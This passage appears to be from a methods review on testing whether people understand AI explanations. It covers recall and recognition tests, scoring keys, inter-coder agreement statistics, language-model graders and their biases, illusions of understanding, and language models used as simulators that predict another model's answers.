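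Sivaprasad and colleagues analysed the answers of 49 people who read explanations of a model that predicts heart disease. For each patient, people ticked the features they thought mattered, then read the explanation and ticked again. The explanation was on the same page as the second list, so this tested reading more than memory. The average error rose from 0.07 for simple explanations to 0.13 for complex ones when they covered a single prediction, and from 0.19 to 0.30 when they covered the whole model. People's ratings of their own understanding hardly changed.

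Some of those errors may come from the answer key. The complex explanations used phrases such as "even if not a heavy smoker". The researchers counted smoking as important because the model checks it, but about half or more of the participants left such features out. A reader could reasonably take "even if" to mean that smoking made no difference for this patient.

### Writing the answer key

Researchers should write the scoring key before they read any answers, so they aren't tempted to fit it to what people wrote. Memory researchers usually split the text into idea units, small pieces of information that a person can remember or forget separately. In *Impact of mistreatment on the learning of novice medical students*, two researchers independently split a medical text this way and then resolved their disagreements. They turned one sentence about low blood sugar into four units, including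 "insulin can cause hypoglycaemia".

Dana's explanation has about three units: that missed payments counted, that existing debt counted, and that these two counted most in this decision. The key also has to settle borderline answers in advance. "Late bills" probably means missed payments, but "bad credit history" could mean either feature or both. *Memory and False Memory for Information That Is Either Expected or Unexpected* (2025) describes scoring the same answers in three ways: a lenient one that accepted synonyms, a strict one that required the same idea units, and one that accepted only the exact sentences. Readers need to know if an explanation produces an uplift under lenient scoring but not under strict scoring.

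*Examining the Potential Benefits of Affirming Values on Memory for Educational Information* (2025) gave credit for partly remembered units and none for wrong ones. This is a sensible way to measure how much people retained, but it scores a false statement the same as a missing one. False statements should be counted separately, because a bank employee who gives Dana a false reason does more harm than one who admits forgetting it.

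Giving some units more weight than others is risky because raters may disagree about which ones matter most. In *Working memory capacity as a predictor of text idea recall* (2025), five raters sorted 57 units into main ideas, secondary ideas and details. Their agreement was 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it rose to only 0.27 after they discussed the worst disagreements.

### Checking that coders agree

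Two coders should score the same answers independently, without knowing who saw the explanation. In the medical study, two doctors did this for 20% of the answers and agreed well (0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). One researcher then scored the rest.

The percentage of answers on which two coders agree can be misleading when a code is rare. Suppose each coder finds a false claim about income in six of 100 answers, but only three of those answers are flagged by both. The coders agree on 94 answers, but in 91 of them neither coder found the claim. Of the nine answers in which at least one coder found it, they agree on only three.

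Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Two coders who each marked six of the 100 answers at random would agree on 0.06² + 0.94² = 88.7% of the answers. With an observed agreement of 0.94, kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.887)/(1 − 0.887), or about 0.47. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) reports the same pattern. Five codes had a kappa below 0.61 even though the coders agreed on at least 93% of answers, and all five were rare.

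Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is less affected by rare codes. For the two coders above, AC1 is 0.93. Agreement on the same answers can therefore look mediocre or excellent depending on the statistic, so it is best to publish the counts as well.

A correlation between coders is weaker evidence because it doesn't measure differences in strictness. If one coder always gives one mark more than the other, their scores still correlate perfectly.

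### Using a language model as the grader

Scoring by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use language models to do it. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, Zhao and Li (2026) had three models score 996 short science answers three times each. The scores hardly changed between runs, with reliabilities of 0.98 to 0.99 for the averages. But when Zhao and Li converted the scores to right or wrong, agreement with the official labels was only moderate (kappa 0.49 to 0.59), and one model rejected half of the correct answers. Because a model can make the same mistake on every run, researchers still need to compare its scores with people's.

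In a test of explanations, a grader's errors matter most when they change the difference between the groups being compared. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) reports that an AI agent marked handwritten exams about 0.68 marks too generously, even with detailed rubrics. If it added the same amount to both groups' marks, the difference between them would stay the same.

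Graders that avoid extreme scores are more of a problem, because they can shrink the uplift. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, tested 22 current models on school essays marked from 1 to 6. The 18 models with downloadable weights gave an average of 2.15 to essays that people had given a 1, and 4.00 to essays that people had given a 6, so a five-point gap shrank to less than two. The best of the four commercial models agreed with human raters about as well as human raters agree with each other, though in a test on only 50 essays.

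Averaging several models' marks may not help. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) compared three models on 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. All three gave weak work too many marks and strong work too few, so their average did the same. Agreement with human markers also varied by university, so a good result on one set of answers is weak evidence about another. On a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more, the best method scored 0.62 at one university and 0.35 at another.

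If graders favour a certain writing style, an explanation could seem to improve understanding when it hasn't, because people who have read a fluent explanation may copy its vocabulary without understanding it any better. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) rewrote correct answers in informal language and told two models to ignore style when grading them. The models still took off 1.9 and 1.2 points out of 10 on essays, though they showed little bias in maths and programming. Walsh and Ivan (2026), who work for a testing company, found in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* that their own newer system was much more robust. Randomly changing as many as 30% of the characters barely affected its scores, and adding a stock phrase raised them only slightly. They had designed the system to reward specific content, which probably helped, but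 its models were also newer.

A model may struggle to decide whether a two-line answer mentions missed payments, even though people should find this easier than marking an essay. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) analysed 890 results on children's short answers and found that some of the questions people scored most easily were the hardest for models, though many of those models are now old.

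Studies of story recall are closer to a recall test for explanations. *Automated Scoring of Narrative Recall Assessments Using Large Language Models* (Kleiman, Rader and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of about 0.65 between GPT-4o's scores and human scores, with 28 participants. According to a conference abstract from the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, language models' scores matched people's closely for word-for-word recall but only moderately for the general idea and for distortions. A researcher counting false additions needs a grader that scores distortions well.

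It is sensible to have people code a random sample of answers from each group and compare the model's coding with theirs. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), two experimenters coded 379 explanations, 10% of the total, and refined GPT-4o's instructions until its coding agreed with theirs (AC1 of 0.83 for whether an explanation mentioned a feature). They measured agreement on the same answers they had used to refine the instructions, so agreement may be lower on the other 90%. Coding a second sample after fixing the instructions would give a fairer estimate of agreement. In a study with only a few dozen participants, people may as well code every answer.

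### Naming features and saying which way they pushed

*Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention* (Richter, Schütze and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 students' memory for explanations. The students first answered ten questions about themselves, on subjects such as gender, health and political views. The researchers wanted to know whether emotions affect memory, so they then had 15 students spend five minutes remembering a frightening event and the other 9 a happy one.

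A program used the ten answers to estimate how willing each student was to take risks. A virtual robot explained whether each answer had pushed the estimate up or down. Later in the same session, the students said aloud which features they remembered. Speech-recognition software transcribed what they said, and the researchers matched the words to the ten feature names by hand. Finally, the students saw each name and indicated whether the feature had pointed to higher or lower risk-taking.

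The students named few features but did fairly well on the direction question. Judging by the published statistical model, a typical student had about a 5% chance of naming the feature used as its reference point and about a 54% chance of naming gender. The chance of answering the direction question correctly at the reference point was about 74%.

These figures don't show that people understood the explanation better than they remembered it. The direction question supplied the feature names and had only two answers, so guessing would give 50%, and correcting for guessing turns 74% into 0.49. Students may also have used stereotypes, for example that men take more risks. In the recall test, they may have remembered "gender" from the questionnaire instead of the explanation. The test couldn't detect this, because the robot had explained all ten features and any of them counted as correct.

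The researchers found no significant effect of emotion on recall, but the study could easily have missed a substantial one. With groups of 15 and 9, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about 1.2 standard deviations or more.

The most striking result came from a programming error that gave most students a wrong explanation of how their attitude to the future had affected the estimate. On the direction question, 80% of the fear group (12 of 15) gave the answer that matched the explanation they had received, compared with 44% of the happy group (4 of 9). A difference this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The scoring also marked students wrong if they had noticed the mistake and gave the correct direction. The experiment is a useful example of a procedure, but it is far too small to settle how emotions affect memory for explanations.

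### Recalling numbers and using them

In *Incremental XAI*, Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) ran a much larger online experiment, with 160 people. An AI predicted house prices, and a simplified copy of it multiplied each of four features by an amount, such as $17,000 per bathroom, then added an "adjustment". The Global group saw one set of amounts for all houses. The Subglobal group saw separate sets for ordinary and large houses. The Incremental group saw one set plus the changes needed for large houses, and the Local group saw different amounts for each house.

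Each person worked through 30 houses. For each one, they first estimated the copy's output and the AI's price without seeing the amounts, then estimated the AI's price again with the amounts visible, and then saw the right answer. After the last house, they entered the amounts from memory, and the researchers measured how far off their answers were.

The groups did about equally well on most of the amounts, with the clear exception of the adjustment. There, the Incremental group's average error was about $456,000 smaller than that of the Global and Local groups, a large difference even for an adjustment of around minus $1 million. The Incremental group was not significantly better than the Subglobal group.

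This was cued recall, because the screen showed the feature names. People could also enter trial values and see the price they produced, so some may have worked out a plausible adjustment instead of remembering it. The Local group had never seen one set of amounts for all houses and had to infer it from many examples, so its errors weren't simply failures of memory. A fair recall score would compare each group's answers with what that group had seen.

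Errors in dollars are also hard to compare across features. A $10,000 error is serious for the value of a bathroom but trivial for the adjustment. Percentage errors would be easier to compare.

The Global and Local groups were about equally bad at recalling the adjustment, but the Global group was worse at estimating the AI's price without the amounts in view, a difference that testing recall alone would have missed. The Global group's average error was $270,000, compared with $173,000 for the other three groups combined. Forgetting was only part of the reason, because the Global amounts approximated the AI's prices poorly. Someone who remembered every amount and made no arithmetic mistakes would still have been off by about $68,000 on average across the houses in the dataset.

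### What recall misses

Someone who recites Dana's explanation perfectly gets full marks in free recall, even if they have no idea what the model will do with Sam. Other people understand an explanation but lack the words for it. Programming teachers face this problem with "Explain in Plain English" questions, in which students describe what a piece of code does. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) notes that these questions test both whether students understand the code and whether they can explain it. People writing in a second language, or about an unfamiliar field, may lose marks for how they explain it. In the heart-disease study, most feature errors involved cholesterol. People often picked the wrong one of several cholesterol measures, which the researchers suspect was due to either inattention or unfamiliar medical terms.

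People can also remember part of an explanation in a form that the scoring doesn't count. One student interviewed for *Rules or Weights?* tried to picture the decision tree but sometimes couldn't work out which attributes belonged in it. If she were asked to list feature names, she would seem to remember almost nothing, though a drawing might show that she remembered the tree's shape. Researchers can let people answer in words or diagrams, or follow the open question with a cued one to see whether only the names were missing.

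### Delay and notes

Both experiments tested memory soon after the explanation, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people had little time to learn. Scores usually fall with time, and which teaching method works better can also change. In a 2006 experiment, Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read a passage and then either reread it or try to recall it. Five minutes later, the students who had reread it remembered more (81% against 75%). A week later, those who had practised recalling it remembered more (56% against 42%). The ranking of AI explanations could also change if people were tested later.

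The same result means an immediate recall test can improve people's scores on a delayed one. Testing a different group each time avoids this but requires twice as many people.

After a delay, people may also fill gaps with what they already believe. Dana's explanation matches most people's ideas about banks, so they could seem to remember it when they are only guessing. An explanation that named years in job and loan size would test memory better, provided the model had really used those features.

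If people take notes, a delay before the test may make no difference. Someone who has copied out the explanation or photographed the screen can answer perfectly a month later, but their score then shows only that they can find and read their notes. Researchers can't reliably prevent note-taking in online studies, but they can ask people afterwards whether they took notes and promise that the answer won't affect their pay. Answers that repeat the explanation word for word also suggest note-taking. If the bank's staff will have notes when they speak to customers, allowing notes makes the test more realistic, but the researcher should then ask staff to use the explanation, because reciting it would show very little.

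## When prediction, recognition and stated rules disagree

A person can pass one test of an explanation and fail another. To find out how often this happens, researchers have to give the same people several tests. Baer and colleagues did this with their simulated AI, whose rule they knew.

### One group of people, four results

Their participants looked at graphs of a wandering line. The researchers generated each line at random, then added a peak to make it Class A or a valley to make it Class B. The addition took up 15% of the line and could come anywhere along it. The random part had peaks and valleys of much the same size, so the added one was hard to spot and people needed the heatmap, which coloured the stretch that decided the class. The colouring didn't show whether that stretch was a peak or a valley, so people still had to work out what to look for.

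Baer and colleagues tested how accurate a heatmap has to be before it helps. They split 200 people into four groups and shifted the coloured stretch sideways by a different amount for each group, so that it overlapped the correct stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After practising with feedback, everyone predicted the class of 20 new graphs and then described the pattern they thought the AI used.

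| Overlap with the right stretch | People | Average prediction score | Named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 (27%) |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 (33%) |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 (8%) |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 (4%) |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. People with the 70% and 55% heatmaps predicted significantly worse than people with fully correct ones, and none of them got more than 15 of the 20 graphs right. The gap in prediction between the 85% group and the fully correct group could be due to chance. In the written accounts, the 85% group did slightly better, but a difference of three people means little.

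Participants also rated statements about the explanations, including one about whether they understood how the AI works. For the group with fully correct heatmaps, this gives four ways to count the people who understood:

| Measure | People who passed | Share of the 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they understood how the AI works | about 30 | 59% |
| Predicted at least 16 of 20 graphs correctly | 23 | 45% |
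| Named the rule | 14 | 27% |
| Predicted at least 16 correctly and named the rule | 12 | 24% |

A researcher could truthfully report either that most of these people understood the AI or that fewer than a quarter did. Luck explains very little of the second row, because someone guessing would get 16 or more right only about once in 170 attempts. But the cut-off is a choice, and more people would have passed with a lower one.

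Results on the two tests are clearly related. Of the 14 people who named the rule, 12 predicted well. If the two abilities were unrelated, only about six people would have passed both tests. Yet 11 of the 37 people who did not name the rule also predicted well. Of these 11, nine named a wrong pattern and two reported no pattern.

With the 85% heatmaps, naming the rule was less closely linked to judging the graphs correctly. Seventeen people named the rule, but only eight of them got at least 16 graphs right. Some may have known the rule but misjudged the graphs because the colour partly covered an irrelevant stretch of line. Even with a perfect heatmap, the random part of a line could hide the peak or valley, so someone who applied the rule correctly every time might not have scored 100%.

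Baer and colleagues treat the written accounts as exploratory, with good reason. People found the pattern hard to describe in a few sentences, and the two coders initially disagreed on 27 of the 200 answers. The coders also marked every account against the AI's rule rather than what the heatmap showed. In the groups with misplaced heatmaps, people who described the coloured stretch accurately could therefore be marked wrong, which partly explains the low counts in those groups.

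The scores may have been close to 50% because the misplaced heatmaps contained too little information to help, or because they drew people's attention away from the part of the line that mattered. There was no group without heatmaps, so the results can't distinguish between these two causes.

Across the four groups, 23 people wrote only about the heatmap, for example that the AI concentrated on the hot areas, and didn't mention the line itself. They may have had trouble understanding the explanation rather than the AI, and a prediction score can't distinguish between the two. In their paper on the chatbot Explanation Navigator, Xuan and colleagues point out that testing whether people can predict a model doesn't directly show whether they understood the explanation.

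### Good performance with half the rule

An older experiment found a similar split between performing well and giving a good account. *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009), by Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami, tested 211 people. Participants studied examples of a system's decisions together with one of several kinds of explanation. They then supplied missing values in a fill-in-the-blanks test and gave reasons for particular decisions in a reasoning test. They also wrote an account of how the system worked.

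Explanations of why the system had made a decision led people to understand the system better and trust it more. People who were told why it had not made a different decision understood the system less well, but still performed adequately.

For example, suppose the bank's model approves applicants who have missed fewer than three payments and owe less than £8,000, and rejects everyone else. Dana fails both conditions. If she asks why she was rejected, "because you missed three payments" is a true answer that leaves out her debt. A participant who learns only the condition about missed payments will be wrong only about applicants who have missed fewer than three payments but owe £8,000 or more. If one applicant in ten is like that, the participant will predict 90% of decisions correctly but be able to state only half the rule.

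Including more applicants with large debts would lower the prediction score but would not change the written account. The gap between the two tests therefore depends partly on which cases the researcher includes.

The question format can also change which model seems easiest to understand. *Interpretable Models for Understanding Immersive Simulations* (2019) compared 12 models that describe what happens in a simulated world. One group did forward simulation and another did a two-option forced-choice test. The best model in forward simulation scored 83%, while a different model scored highest in the forced-choice test, with 82%. The paper favors the forced-choice test because scores in forward simulation varied so much that no model was clearly best. But people in the forced-choice test saw four images of each period of the simulation, while people in forward simulation saw one. The study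 also used only two runs of the simulation, so the rankings could easily change with different runs.

### Why producing an answer is usually harder

*Multiple-Choice and Short-Answer Exam Performance in a College Classroom* (2011) compared matched questions in the two formats in a real course. Students did significantly better on the multiple-choice versions, which show the right answer among the options. The paper warns that multiple-choice exams may overestimate what students have learned.

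In *Comparison of performance on multiple-choice questions and open-ended questions*, Wooten, Cool and colleagues (2014) asked introductory astronomy students to choose an option and then explain their choice. The researchers scored how much relevant evidence each explanation contained, and two astronomy teachers set the minimum needed to support the right option. After a lab class, and again at the end of the semester, more students chose the right option than gave enough evidence for it. Some of that gap comes from lucky guesses, and some depends on the teachers' minimum, since a stricter one would have widened the gap without any change in what the students knew.

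Tulving (1968), in *When is recall higher than recognition?*, gave two reasons why people usually do better on recognition tests than on recall tests: a recognition test has fewer possible answers to choose from, and identifying something takes less information than reproducing it.

Both reasons apply to the graphs. People made predictions by choosing between two classes while looking at the line and the colouring. They described the rule after the last graph had gone, and had to come up with one pattern out of all those a line can have. Some gap between the two tests was therefore likely even if people used the same knowledge in both.

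### When people can recall what they fail to recognise

Recognition can be harder than recall. Tulving had 16 students learn 48 word pairs, such as "tooth" and "ache" or "air" and "port". They practised until they could recall the second word of every pair when shown the first, twice in a row. He then gave them a sheet with the 48 second words and 48 new ones, and unlimited time to tick those they had learned. On average, they missed 4.6 of the words they had just recalled and wrongly ticked fewer than one new word, so they weren't ticking at random.

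The students had learned "port" as the ending of "airport". "Air" helped them recall it, but "port" alone in an alphabetical list was a weaker reminder. Tulving concluded that recall can exceed recognition only when the recall test gives a better reminder. He thought free recall, with no reminders, would certainly have produced a lower score than recognition.

Tulving and Donald Thomson produced a much larger reversal in 1973, which *Encoding specificity revisited* describes. People learned pairs such as "whisky" and "WATER", then saw a different word, such as "lake", and wrote down six words it brought to mind. Many wrote "water". They then circled the words on their own lists that they remembered learning, but caught only 24% of the learned words they had written. When they later saw the original reminders, such as "whisky", they recalled 63% of the learned words.

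The usual interpretation is that people had stored "water" as something to drink, and "lake" made them think of something to swim in. The two percentages cover slightly different sets of words, because people could only circle words they had written down, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. The effect also varied greatly between words. People recognised "queen" and "bug" more than half the time but never recognised "cold" or "light".

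*Encoding specificity revisited* repeated the procedure with nouns while varying how the words in each pair were related. Recognition ranged from 27% to 53%. It was lowest when a word was learned with an unrelated partner ("WOMAN" with "floor") and the later reminder was similar to it in meaning ("female"). Matching the kind of relationship at learning and at test often helped, but one mismatched combination did as well as one of the matched ones.

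In a test of explanations, then, a badly worded option can hide what people know. Suppose Dana's explanation said "missed payments" and the correct option says "repayment behaviour". A participant may not connect the two, yet answer correctly when asked "What had Dana done in the past two years that counted against her?", because that question contains a cue that the option lacks. Conversely, an option that copies the explanation's words makes recognition too easy. If people do better in one format, researchers should therefore check whether the wording of the two questions could explain the difference.

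In the experiments, students had minutes to learn lists of single words. The results show that the order can reverse, but they are weak evidence of how often it does so when people read a paragraph about a loan.

A drawing task gives a less artificial comparison. In Lawson's *The science of cycology* (2006), people completed a sketch of a bicycle by adding the missing parts of the frame, the pedals and the chain. They then tried to choose the correct version of each from four pictures. Lawson counted only mistakes that would stop a bicycle from working properly, such as a chain that went round both wheels. The table shows the share of people who made each mistake. The first group had 81 people, most of whom seldom or never cycled. The second had 94 similar people. Lawson told the second group in advance that she was interested in how a bicycle works, not in how well they drew.

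| Mistake | First group: drawing | First group: choosing | Second group: drawing | Second group: choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | 12% | 26% | 23% | 46% |
| Pedals | 7% | 4% | 11% | 5% |
| Chain | 36% | 28% | 50% | 43% |
| At least one | 44% | 40% | 60% | 55% |

Choosing was slightly easier overall, so poor drawing skills were not the main problem. But about twice as many people chose a wrong frame as drew one, perhaps because of the scoring. Lawson counted a drawn frame as wrong if it joined the front and back wheels, which would make steering impossible, so someone who was unsure could avoid the mistake by drawing too little. In the forced-choice task, the same person had to choose one complete frame, and three of the four were wrong. Everyone also drew before choosing, on the same side of the same sheet, so some may have looked for the picture most like their own drawing.

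### Why people say they understand

People rate their own understanding higher than they score on almost any test of it. One cause is the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to think we understand how things work in more detail than we do, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* summarises their method. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work. Next, they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

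People rated their understanding of mechanisms lower after trying to explain them. They overestimated this understanding more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta).

The size of the drop varies between studies. In Lawson's first group, participants' average rating of their knowledge of bicycles fell from 4.6 out of 7 before the tasks to 4.5 afterwards. In the second group it fell from 4.2 to 4.0, and neither drop was significant. Her participants drew and chose pictures but did not have to write out a chain of causes, and nobody told them the right answers, so they may not have noticed their mistakes. Most cycling enthusiasts made no mistakes, and their ratings rose slightly.

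Even a clear drop in self-rated understanding may not mean that people found a gap in their knowledge of the thing they explained. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining something unrelated can also lower people's ratings. If bank staff rate their understanding of the loan model lower after explaining it, comparing them with a group that explained a can opener instead would show how much of the drop was specific to explaining the model.

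The illusion also affects AI explanations. Chromik, Eiband and Butz (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, studied people without technical training who saw explanations of single predictions, in which each feature added to or subtracted from the result. Such explanations leave people to work out from individual cases how the model behaves in general. People rated their own understanding lower when the researchers examined what they had worked out.

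The question itself may cause part of the problem. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* argues that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works inside. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect it, not how short-range radio waves carry sound. Similarly, a participant who has learned to get through 20 graphs could agree with "I understand how the AI works" and mean that they know what to do. Participants would be less likely to interpret "Could you tell someone what the AI looks for in the line?" that way.

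Explanations that stay on the screen could make people overestimate their understanding even more. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know whatever they can easily look up, and predicts that such illusions will grow as AI systems make information easier to get. It also notes that some overestimation by people who know little is due to regression to the mean. A very low test score is often partly bad luck, so the person's self-rating would tend to look too high even if they judged themselves without bias.

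In the experiment with the graphs, people's ratings of their own understanding fell much more slowly than their ability. With the 55% heatmaps, the average prediction score was close to chance and two of 48 people named the rule, but 37% said they understood how the AI works. With the 70% heatmaps, 40% said so.

When the heatmaps were fully correct, higher ratings went with better predictions, but only weakly to moderately (correlations of 0.28 to 0.43 for the five statements). In the other groups the correlations were mostly close to zero. Ratings were also almost unrelated to scores among people who saw correct heatmaps but got fewer than 16 graphs right. Baer and colleagues call this split exploratory because dividing people by their scores weakens any correlation with those scores. If this result holds up, ratings are least useful for identifying the people who didn't understand.

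The five ratings agreed closely with one another (0.65 to 0.83), but this alone doesn't show that the questionnaire was a good measure. The ratings would also agree if all five recorded a general feeling of satisfaction.

Some researchers still rely on participants' ratings alone. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at visual explanations of AI decisions in seven scenarios, with and without an added explanation written by a language model. The added text raised perceived understanding and perceived trust. People with a master's degree or higher gained about as much perceived understanding as those with less education. These ratings are useful evidence of how the text made people feel, but a fluent paragraph that taught them nothing could have had the same effect.

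Response format can change what people say they want from an explanation. Riveiro and Thill (2022), in *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, showed people scenarios with a program that classifies texts and asked which explanation they would prefer. One group chose from a list and another answered in their own words. When the program did what people expected, most wanted no explanation, and the rest mainly wanted to know which features of the text had led to the output. When it did something unexpected, people who chose from a list agreed less with one another, while those who wrote freely slightly favoured an explanation of how the system works internally.

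Riveiro and Thill think this sensitivity to format may explain some of the disagreement between studies. The difference could arise because the list made people consider kinds of explanation they would never have asked for, or because the researchers had to sort the free answers into types. A question about preferences has no right answer, so neither format can be used to correct the other.

### Did the good predictors understand the AI?

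Eleven people who were shown correct heatmaps predicted the AI's decisions well but did not name its rule. Baer and colleagues suggest that some people may have learned to associate the shape under the colour with a class, without forming an accurate idea of how the AI decides. They may instead have understood the rule but been unable to put it into words.

Difficulty with wording seems a weak explanation in this case. Participants could have stated the rule without technical vocabulary, for example as "up in the red part is A, down is B". We might expect people who lack the words to answer vaguely or say that they found no pattern. Only two of the eleven reported no pattern, and the other nine named the wrong feature.

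Yet the nine can't have been relying on just any wrong idea, because they got at least 16 new graphs right. One wrong answer in the study was the position of the coloured stretch, which had no connection with the class. Anyone who wrote that position mattered and still predicted well must have been using something else, perhaps without knowing it.

Some of the nine may have had a rule that was nearly right. A peak starts with a rise, so a person who looked for a line going up at the left edge of the coloured stretch would often predict correctly. If they wrote that the AI looks for an upward trend, the coders would have marked them wrong, even though they may have partly understood what the AI does.

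"Prediction without understanding" therefore probably overstates the gap in this experiment. The invented AI based its classification only on the shape of the line in one place, so a person who reliably linked that shape to a class knew most of what there was to know. They may not have known that the AI used nothing else.

It is much easier to predict a real model's decisions without understanding the model. In the example above, the participant who knows only about missed payments predicts 90% of the bank's decisions without knowing that debt matters. That participant would wrongly expect the model to approve someone with no missed payments and £20,000 of debt.

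### Questions that would separate the two readings

Baer and colleagues recommend interviews, or having people think aloud while they predict, because a single written answer can't show what a person has learned. People who think aloud give their reasons as they predict, so they are less likely to make up a tidy rule afterwards. But thinking aloud may also change how they do the task, since someone who has to justify each prediction may look harder for a rule.

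Participants could also draw a Class A graph and colour the part that the AI would use. A person who draws a peak and colours it has given the rule without having to put it into words. If most of the eleven could do this, the written question was at fault.

A recognition question could follow, with wrong options taken from the incorrect patterns people wrote: the overall trend, how much the line varies, and the position of the coloured stretch. It should come last, because people may realise that the right pattern fits the graphs only after reading it as an option.

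The most informative addition would be graphs for which the answer depends on which rule a person uses. For example, a line might climb steadily from left to right but have a valley in the coloured stretch. The AI's rule puts it in Class B, while someone who goes by the overall trend will answer A. Ten such graphs would show which rule a person follows, whatever rule they write down. Researchers can also ask counterfactual questions, such as whether the class would change if a peak outside the coloured stretch became a valley. The class should stay the same, so a person who expects it to change has not understood what the colour means.

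Researchers could also test the written accounts by giving each one to new people who have never seen the AI's decisions and asking them to predict its decisions on the 20 graphs from the description alone. If they do well with an account that the coders marked wrong, it contained more of the rule than the coders recognized. If an account marked right leads to poor predictions, the coders probably gave too much credit for a passing mention of "peaks". Baer and colleagues have published their data, so researchers wouldn't need to run the original experiment again.

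At the bank, the researcher could question staff who predict the model's decisions well but write that it "mainly looks at income". The researcher could show them pairs of applicants who differ only in income, and other pairs who differ only in missed payments. Staff whose predictions change with missed payments but not with income know more than they wrote. If their predictions change with income but not with missed payments, they probably scored well because applicants with low incomes had also missed more payments, and they will predict wrongly for applicants who earn little and always pay on time.

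## Using a language model as the test-taker

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to test a language model's free-text explanations by having people predict the model's answers to related questions. For factual questions, they produced ten altered questions per explanation and had three people judge each one, or 30 judgements per explanation. Because this was slow and expensive, they also tried a simulator, a language model that takes the test in place of a person. Many studies from 2025 and 2026 use only simulators.

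In one of their examples, GPT-4 answered that a BLT is hard to get in Casablanca because it contains bacon and people in Morocco rarely eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said pork belly is not hard to find there.

The usual procedure now has five steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer and its explanation.
2. Alter the question.
3. Show a simulator the original question, the answer, the explanation and the altered question, and ask what the model will answer.
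4. Ask again without showing the explanation.
5. Put the altered question to the model itself and score both predictions.

Chen and colleagues left out the fourth step, so they couldn't measure uplift. They kept only the altered questions that the explanation seemed to answer, and 77–84% of people's predictions on factual questions were right. People who had seen only the original answer might have done just as well. The test could at least detect very bad explanations. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected, the score fell from 83% to 38%.

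### Four studies with different results

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that explanations help language models predict a model's answers. They had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer two-option questions about short descriptions of people or situations, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The altered question described another case that differed in at most two features. Averaged over the five models making the predictions, the explanations raised accuracy by 4 to 11 points, depending on the model that wrote them.

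*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a larger uplift. The study used yes-or-no questions on general knowledge and altered them in seven ways. A weaker simulator, GPT-3.5, gained about 31 points, and a stronger one, GPT-4.1, gained about 15. The 28 people who took a version of the same test gained 2 points.

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), the same two researchers then compared kinds of explanation. Three models answered questions about encyclopaedia passages, and the simulator had to write out its prediction of each model's answer to another question on the same passage. Step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exact matches by 18–24 percentage points. Naming the sentence that most influenced the answer raised it by 10–17 points, and a justification written after the answer raised it by only 3–4. Naming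 the most influential words made almost no difference.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would This Change Your Answer?*, 2026) started with odd behaviour on realistic prompts, most of them from real users. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 replies. When an AI agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. Simulators had to judge whether an edit like this would change how often the behaviour occurred.

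Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations from two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, on five simulators ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The models' ordinary explanations gave no uplift. After the researchers trained both models on thousands of explanations backed by experiments, the models' explanations helped the weak simulators but made the strong ones worse.

### Why strong simulators gain less

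If a simulator correctly predicts 92 of a model's 100 answers without an explanation, even a perfect explanation can add only 8 points. An explanation that lets the simulator correct half its mistakes adds 4 points. For a weaker simulator that starts at 60%, correcting half the mistakes adds 20 points, although the explanation is no better.

Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the uplift by the largest uplift possible:

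normalised gain = (score with explanation − score without) / (100% − score without)

In the example, this gives 50% for both simulators. The table applies the formula to the average scores of their five simulators.

| Simulator | Without explanation | With explanation | Uplift | Share of possible uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 11.9 | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 | 33% |
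| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 11.3 | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 5.2 | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 4.8 | 23% |

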